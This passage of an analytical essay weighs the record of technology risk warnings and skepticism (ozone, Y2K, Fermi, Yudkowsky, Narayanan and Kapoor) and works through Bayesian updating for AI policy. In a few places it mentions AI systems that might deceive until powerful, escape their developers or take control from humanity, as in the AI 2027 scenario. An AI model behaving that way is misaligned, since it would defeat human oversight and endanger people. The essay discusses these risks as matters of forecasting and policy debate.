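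The simulated loss for 2065 is probably higher than what would really have happened. Growth of 3 percent a year from 1987 would have increased emissions about tenfold by then, and governments would presumably have reacted as the damage became obvious. But the hole was real, so this affects only the size of the disaster that was avoided. The UN's weather agency, WMO (2026), ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. At its peak it was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million tons for 1990–2010. Weather changes the hole from year to year, so one good year does not prove recovery.

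The year-2000 computer bug, or Y2K, is harder to judge. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year and would have read 2000 as 1900. People feared power cuts, bank failures and grounded aircraft. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, estimates that the United States spent $100 billion on preparations, which the committee considered justified. On January 1, 2000, there were hundreds of reported faults but no serious disruption.

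Tests before that date had shown that some of the danger was real. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, reports that when a Swedish nuclear plant set its reactor's computers to January 1, 2000, they shut the reactor down. Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. The repairs missed some faults. A program used in nine British hospitals miscalculated women's ages, so more than 150 pregnant women got wrong results from Down's syndrome screening.

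But the comparison with less prepared places favors the skeptics. Governments had expected serious trouble in countries such as Italy and Russia and advised travelers to avoid them, but those countries had few problems. The Australian economist John Quiggin, in *Y2K*, recalls that he and a few others had predicted this. They accepted that critical systems needed checking, but thought most organizations should fix faults as they appeared. Predicted failure rates for the chips built into other machines were also far too high. According to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, experts had expected 2 to 3 percent of them to fail, but later tests suggested 0.001 percent.

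Thomas argues that late starters benefited from other people's work. Suppliers had already corrected their products, and automatic tools had cut the cost of repairing a line of code from a dollar or more to a few cents. That explains how a country could catch up quickly, but it is less convincing for small businesses and schools that did almost nothing. Thomas had led a consulting firm's Y2K work and Quiggin had publicly doubted the danger, so each was defending his own past judgment. Thomas concedes that suppliers, consultants and headline seekers exaggerated the threat. On balance, the warning seems to have been true for many large, old systems and a false alarm for most small organizations. Quiggin says almost no serious research has compared the costs and benefits, so nobody knows how much of the money was wasted.

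### Old fears of new technology

Risk skeptics also appeal to a much longer history. In *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015) examined recurring worries about technology, including the fear that machines would put people out of work. John Maynard Keynes wrote about technological unemployment during the Great Depression. In the two centuries before and after such warnings, machines replaced many kinds of labor, but most people who wanted work eventually found other jobs, and living standards rose greatly. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth state their conclusion in the title of *Historical predictions that technology would bring calamity have largely failed*.

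One of the failed fears was a form of capability skepticism. Mokyr and colleagues describe how the economist Alvin Hansen worried in 1938 that growth was ending because population growth and technological innovation were exhausted. Growth soon resumed, which shows that Hansen underestimated technology but isn't evidence about whether people overestimate its dangers.

The blogger algon33 replies that many of the fears people now laugh at came true. Machines did put textile workers out of work, and the number of handloom weavers in Britain fell from roughly 240,000 in the 1820s to a few thousand by the 1860s. Writing did make people memorize less, a fear that Plato recorded. Coffee houses did help revolutionaries organize. Camille Desmoulins called Parisians to arms outside a café two days before the storming of the Bastille in 1789.

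Algon33 also includes television, which supposedly destroyed people's ability to read complex works, but gives no evidence for that. The other examples are better, and show that a fear often combines a prediction about what will change with a judgment about how bad the change will be. Weavers did lose their trade, as predicted, but the lasting mass unemployment that people feared didn't follow. Algon33 agrees that these inventions did more good than harm, but points out that people who valued what disappeared might not agree. A weaver who lost his trade at 50, for example, gained little from his grandchildren's higher wages.

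Quillette's *The Fallacy of Techno-Optimism* (2019) objects to the argument from history. Before 2008, models of American house prices didn't allow for a collapse because their data contained none. The article considers it even worse to use the record of one technology to predict the effects of another, as when people compare worries about driverless cars with the horse-and-buggy industry's protests. The objection goes too far, since a base rate from similar cases is often the best place to start. But fears about coffee, looms and CFCs have little in common, and the record depends on which of them a person counts.

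Even a long run of false alarms does not rule out a rare disaster. Suppose 100 comparable warnings of catastrophe had all proved false. The chance that the next one is true could still be as high as about 3 percent, by the calculation Kalra and Paddock used for deaths in self-driving cars. A skeptic could reasonably expect another false alarm at 3 percent, but the swine flu program would have been worth its budget at 2 percent.

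## What the record can and cannot show in debates over AI risk

People who disagree about the dangers of advanced AI draw opposite lessons from this history. Those who warn of catastrophe cite experts who wrongly dismissed new technologies, while risk skeptics cite old panics and failed forecasts by the people giving the warnings. Both sides rely so heavily on the past partly because most of the machines in dispute don't exist yet.

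### Fermi's ten percent

Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* and Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 essay on why nobody should expect a clear alarm before human-level AI share several stories, including Rutherford's "moonshine" remark and Wilbur Wright's despair of flying within fifty years. Ord concludes that a confident dismissal by an eminent scientist is a good reason to doubt a technology, but not a good enough reason "to bet our lives against it".

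The Enrico Fermi story bears most directly on danger. In early 1939, soon after news of uranium fission reached the United States, Leo Szilard wanted physicists to keep their results secret because he feared that Germany might use a chain reaction to build a bomb. Fermi thought a chain reaction was only a "remote possibility". When someone asked him to be more precise, he said ten percent. The physicist Isidor Rabi objected that ten percent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". He said that if he had pneumonia and his doctor gave him a ten percent chance of dying, he would get excited about it.

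Szilard later recalled that he and Fermi had both wanted to be conservative about the possibility of a chain reaction. Fermi thought that meant playing it down, while Szilard thought it meant assuming it would happen and taking precautions. Within weeks, experiments showed that fission releases the extra neutrons a chain reaction needs.

Fermi's forecast of ten percent may not have been a bad one, even though the event happened. One in ten of the events that a good forecaster rates at ten percent should happen, and a single case cannot show whether Fermi was that good. His forecast would have a Brier score of 0.81. A forecast of 0.1 percent would have scored 0.998, which is not much worse, although a government deciding whether to prepare should treat the two forecasts very differently.

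### Four chosen cases

In *Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020), Michael Aird largely agrees with Ord and Yudkowsky about AI but thinks their examples are less clear-cut than they suggest. Ord gives the ten percent figure only in a footnote, and most people who read "remote possibility" will imagine a much lower chance. Rutherford's remark helped to provoke Szilard's idea, and Rutherford may have been trying to hide a potential weapon. Wright's remark was private. Yudkowsky's fourth example is nuclear engineering as a whole, since most people first heard of atomic bombs from the headlines about Hiroshima. Aird points out that the bomb was a secret wartime project, unlike most AI research at the time he wrote, and that the British, German and Soviet governments also had nuclear programs.

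Aird's larger objection is selection bias. A writer looking for four stories of failure could find them whether experts' confident dismissals had been right 99 percent of the time or 1 percent, so the four stories are almost no evidence about which rate is correct. Four failures in a random sample of four would be very strong evidence for the lower rate, because the chance of drawing them is about 96 percent if dismissals are right 1 percent of the time and 1 in 100 million if they are right 99 percent of the time.

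Several readers defended Ord and Yudkowsky. One argued that the link between Rutherford and Szilard makes the example stronger, since Rutherford could hardly have expected his dismissal to inspire the discovery. Aird partly accepted this. Another replied that an expert who says "remote" and means ten percent misleads listeners as much as one whose forecast is wrong. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, for example, has compared worrying about AI safety to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, which leaves unclear whether he puts the risk at ten percent or one in a million. Aird answered that people can ask for a number, as they did with Fermi. A number would clarify what the expert meant, but the expert's judgment could still be wrong.

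Daniel Kokotajlo, later known for his AI forecasts, argued that hand-picked cases are informative if they come from a small enough set. If there have been only about 100 important inventions, and both aircraft and atomic bombs took almost the whole world by surprise, then at least 2 percent of them did. The figure depends on who writes the list, but 2 percent may be enough to matter if the next surprise could kill everyone.

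The four cases support Ord's modest claim that an expert's dismissal does not reduce a danger to zero, but they cannot show that experts are usually wrong. Better evidence about AI comes from recorded forecasts, such as those in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where both superforecasters and experts underestimated progress on benchmarks. Those questions were about capability, however, and participants' accuracy on the tournament's short-run questions was almost unrelated to how dangerous they thought AI was.

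### The warners' own record

In 2022 Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, examined Yudkowsky's record. Yudkowsky had recently written that humanity was almost certain to die soon because of AI, and Garfinkel thought many readers took this more seriously than they would have from another writer. Garfinkel found a series of dramatic and confident beliefs about technology in Yudkowsky's older work. As a young man, Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology was likely to kill everyone within about a decade, and he organized his working life around preventing it. He was also very sure that AI would leap from modest to superhuman ability in a short time, although later writers pointed out gaps in the arguments for this.

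Garfinkel concluded that Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk deserve no more weight than those of other established researchers. He accepted that Yudkowsky had probably thought about the subject longer than anyone and had developed many of the original arguments. But the first person to take an idea seriously is not always the best judge of whether it is true, because they may be attached to it or may have accepted it on too little evidence. Garfinkel also thought the exact number matters, because whether the risk is 5 percent or 99 percent affects which careers people choose and which projects get funded, and exaggerated fear could harm people's health or drive someone to do something drastic.

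One AI researcher objected that people who develop original ideas will get some things wrong, and that counting errors favors those who say little, since many people with cleaner records have never made a large claim. The researcher also thought that deferring to someone is mainly useful for learning which ideas to take seriously, and that Yudkowsky had done very well by that standard, since many people who once doubted him had moved toward his view. Garfinkel replied that originality and accuracy are separate qualities. He said that among people who already take the danger seriously, the open question is how probable it is.

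Another critic compared the nanotechnology forecast to a bad high school essay. Garfinkel did not accept the comparison because the forecaster, unlike most high school students, founded an organization to prevent the end of the world, and because the old forecast closely resembles the current one.

The weakest part of Garfinkel's case is how he selected and weighed his examples. He picked the ones that came to mind, called them "cherry-picked" in the original post, and later conceded that he had barely explained how to weigh them against Yudkowsky's strengths. Aird's objection to the four famous dismissals therefore applies to Garfinkel's list too. The list shows that Yudkowsky has been confidently wrong about a danger to everyone, but it cannot show how often he is wrong, and it doesn't address his arguments about AI.

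Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who now warns that AI could cause human extinction, made a well-known wrong prediction in 2016, when he said people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outdo them. According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has 55 percent more radiologists than when Hinton spoke. He has withdrawn the prediction.

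People who warn about AI are sometimes right. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like". The interviewer in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) found its predictions "frighteningly accurate". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the best-known critics of his later work, agree that the technical predictions were accurate but say he mostly got the direction of the social effects wrong, which he has conceded. Hinton was also wrong about what institutions would do with AI. Both men erred about society, where an engineer's knowledge helps least, but two people are too few to establish a pattern.

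### AI and earlier scares

Risk skeptics also compare the fear of AI with older scares, including some about earlier language models. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a weak model by today's standards, because it feared that people would misuse it. It released the model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI manipulation of elections, which was widely predicted, has not materialized either. But in the same passage they note that AI companions and the delusions that some chatbots encourage surprised most observers. People worried about the wrong harms, but this does not mean that they worried too much.

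The main objection to comparing AI with earlier technologies is that AI may be fundamentally different. Looms and tractors each replaced some kinds of work, and people moved to others. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that the dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything a person can do, including managing other AI systems. If it will, the fact that weavers' grandchildren found jobs is no reason to expect the same this time. Theahura has heard no good reason to think any human ability is out of reach, and suggests that companies could pay people to record themselves doing whatever a model still does badly. This method may not work for every task.

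A record of extinction warnings also has a built-in bias. If one had come true, nobody would be left to record it, so any society that counts its extinction warnings will find that all of them were false or are still unresolved. A long run of failed warnings is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks. Smaller disasters don't create this problem because they leave survivors to record them.

### Slow diffusion as an argument against alarm

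Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, base their own case on how technologies spread. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, distinguishes between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people to use those products and reorganize their work around them. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers.

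Serious mistakes slow the process further. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in actual use. It had relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic effects of AI to take decades, with adoption slowest where errors do the most harm. They think a growing share of human work will consist of supervising AI. They also predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The claim about persuasion is hard to test because they discount experiments in which people lose nothing by giving in, or only something small such as a £20 bonus, and researchers cannot ethically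 run one in which people would lose a great deal.

The two do not consider themselves AI skeptics, since they compare AI with electricity, but they are skeptical about the risk of losing control of it. In their view, a robot that stole paperclips because its owner had asked for some "as quickly as possible" would fail long before anyone trusted it with an important decision. They know the standard reply, that a clever system might behave well until it had enough power to misbehave. They regard such deception as an engineering problem and argue that better AI will also help people detect it.

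"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system works against its makers' intentions and causes a disaster, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show whether it is. The paper compares it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. The comparison also helps the paper's opponents, because astronomers did not ignore the 2 percent while they were uncertain, and they could measure an asteroid's path far more precisely than anyone can measure the intentions of a future machine.

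### Updates, adoption and replies

In the September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their framework predicts slow effects even if AI's abilities keep growing fast, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it. This makes the thesis hard to refute with benchmark scores. When critics asked what the world would look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it would be much like 2025. They also said that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong "wholesale" than slightly wrong. They thought a wholesale error would become more likely if AI systems learned to improve themselves, which they believed at the time was far off.

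By July 2026 that exception had become more prominent. Narayanan told a machine learning conference in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that the framework is correct "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, such as self-improving AI. He said people should take that possibility seriously, though he still did not expect any laboratory milestone to put everyone out of work at once. A forecast with such an exception is harder to prove wrong than the original, so it deserves less credit if it comes true.

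The evidence on adoption so far mostly fits slow diffusion. In an August 2024 survey cited in the Knight essay, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The guide reports that 12 percent of doctors in a 2024 survey asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent the year before. It also reports that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users tried them on any given day.

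That last figure also shows how quickly a barrier can fall when removing it doesn't require rebuilding factories. Use of thinking models rose dramatically after OpenAI's GPT-5 began choosing one automatically when a question called for it.

Observers in late 2026 still describe a slow start. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, calls AI "a rounding error in everyday life" in *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (2026) and thinks the full change could take a century. Lee Vinsel, a scholar of technology, said in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026) that people have so far adopted these tools in a "totally normal" way, with a few early users showing the rest what works. He added that historians already know the tools are useful for research. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Cal Newport, a computer scientist, argues that warnings of mass job losses rest on hearsay.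 His example is an article by the educator Sal Khan, who had heard that AI agents were "capable" of replacing 80 percent of a call center's staff.

These are mostly impressions, and some figures conflict with them. The combined revenue of three leading AI companies grew about 4.8-fold in 2025, well above what most forecasters expected. A small share of working hours is also consistent with both slow growth and the early part of an S-curve, as early mobile phone sales were.

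The best-known reply to the Knight essay came from the blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI systems become able to take control from humanity. Alexander thinks the central question is whether AI will improve itself. He also sees no reason to think evolution brought people close to the limit of forecasting ability, since predicting elections accurately did not help early humans survive. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human intelligence is special because of people's mastery of their tools, including AI, and not because of their biology. They add that calculating faster helps little in forecasting, unlike in chess. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a less charitable reply, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which might explain its readership but does not show that its content is wrong.

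Slow diffusion is good evidence against sudden mass unemployment, which requires millions of employers to change how they work. It is much weaker evidence against dangers that need only a few users, such as a terrorist attack aided by a capable model, or against a system that escapes from the company developing it. For those cases, Narayanan and Kapoor also propose defenses outside the AI system, such as screening orders for dangerous biological materials and strengthening computer security. They say that a reader could accept their economic argument and reject their safety argument.

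### Whether policymakers should defer to AI experts

In May 2023 Hinton and many other researchers signed a statement that AI poses a risk of extinction. Less than two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, cited such warnings from "scientists and experts" in proposing new international measures. Fisher and Severini (2025) object in *Making AI Inevitable* that he presented one side of a divided field as its common view.

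Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, ask why people expect advanced AI to transform society, leaving aside whether it would be good or bad. They find three underlying disagreements: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can forecast technology, and whether innovation will speed up, hold steady or slow down. They argue that detailed knowledge of today's systems cannot answer these questions. Hinton has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and has said that he is "mildly depressed".

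They also warn about surveys of experts, which Nick Bostrom used in his influential 2014 book *Superintelligence* to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. People who expect such machines are probably more willing to answer questions about them. Only 31 percent responded to the more recent survey, and about two-thirds of the respondents came from conferences that its organizers had run.

Both sides have made bad long-range forecasts by extrapolating curves. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams generalized the growth of coal use into a law of progress and expected the curve to become almost vertical by 2025. Theodore Modis, a critic of such exponential forecasts, fitted an S-curve to internet use in 2005 and expected it to level off at about 72 percent, but about 92 percent of Americans now use the internet. Although Modis had called his figure notional, his error shows that it is no safer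 to assume growth will flatten than to assume it will continue.

Fisher and Severini want governments to consult philosophers, historians and political theorists as well as engineers, but they give no evidence that the non-engineers forecast better. Philip Tetlock's finding that specialists barely outperform well-informed outsiders gives their proposal some support. However, in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the AI experts forecast benchmark results more accurately than the superforecasters did, so technical knowledge seems to have helped there.

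Some of the skepticism that Fisher and Severini describe also depends on technical claims. The economist Daron Acemoglu argued in 2024 that models which learn from human behavior will not do better than humans. Companies have since trained models by rewarding correct answers in mathematics and programming, so the models no longer learn only by imitation. The weakness in Acemoglu's argument would have been much easier for an engineer to spot than for a philosopher. Engineers have much less of an advantage in judging how fast hospitals will change or how much risk a society should accept.

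### How far a skeptic's "no" should move an estimate

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that some new technology will cause a catastrophe, and then a skeptic says it will not. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the new odds of catastrophe:

new odds = old odds × P("no" if dangerous) ÷ P("no" if harmless)

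The two probabilities are how often this skeptic says "no" to technologies that turn out to be dangerous and how often they say "no" to those that turn out harmless. The table compares three skeptics, assuming 10 percent of the technologies they judge are dangerous.

| Skeptic | Says "no" if harmless | Says "no" if dangerous | Verdicts that are right | Chance of catastrophe after a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
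| Constant "no" | 100% | 100% | 90% | 10% |
| Some insight | 90% | 30% | 88% | 3.6% |
| Great insight | 95% | 5% | 95% | 0.6% |

When a skeptic with some insight says "no", the odds fall by a factor of three, from 1:9 to 1:27, or 1 chance in 28. A skeptic who always says "no" is right slightly more often, but that answer should not change the government's mind, because the skeptic would have said "no" either way.

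A skeptic's record on dangerous technologies matters most here, but no such record exists for AI, because no skeptic has judged a series of possible AI catastrophes of which some happened. A good record on flying cars or battery prices is weak evidence of how well a skeptic judges AI risk.

A second skeptic with some insight would lower the chance from 3.6 percent to 1.2 percent if the two had judged independently. If the second merely repeated the first, the estimate should stay at 3.6 percent. Experts who read the same papers and work at the same few companies are only partly independent, whether they doubt the danger or agree that it is great.

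Suppose the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, and a $100 billion precaution would halve the chance of it. The precaution is worth buying if that chance is above 2 percent. If the skeptic with some insight says "no," the technology is probably harmless, but the precaution still prevents an expected loss of about $179 billion, so the government should buy it. If the skeptic with great insight says "no," the precaution prevents an expected loss of only $29 billion, and the government should not buy it. Rabi made the same point. Fermi could have been right that a chain reaction was unlikely and still wrong to treat that as a reason for doing nothing.

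In the Knight essay, Narayanan and Kapoor reject this way of making AI policy. They argue that nobody can derive the starting probability from similar past events or a precise model, so estimates vary by orders of magnitude. This objection is serious because the result depends on the starting probability. If the government had started at 0.3 percent, a "no" from the skeptic with some insight would lower the probability to 0.1 percent. If it had started at 30 percent, the same answer would lower it to 12.5 percent. The 2 percent threshold lies between these results, so the calculation cannot settle the policy. Anyone who treats extinction as an infinite loss can also justify any expense, however small the probability.

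They also doubt that people know whether a precaution would raise or lower the risk. Restricting powerful AI to a few licensed companies might make a catastrophe less likely, or it might leave everyone dependent on the same few flawed systems. If the restriction makes a catastrophe more likely, it can't be justified as a precaution, however likely a catastrophe was to begin with.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer measures that would help, or at least do no harm, whichever side is right, such as research on risks, early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. These measures cost less, so they are also easier to justify in the calculation that Narayanan and Kapoor reject. In the invented example, a $1 billion program that reduced the chance of catastrophe by only a twentieth would be worth buying at any probability above 0.2 percent, even after the best of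 the three skeptics had said "no".
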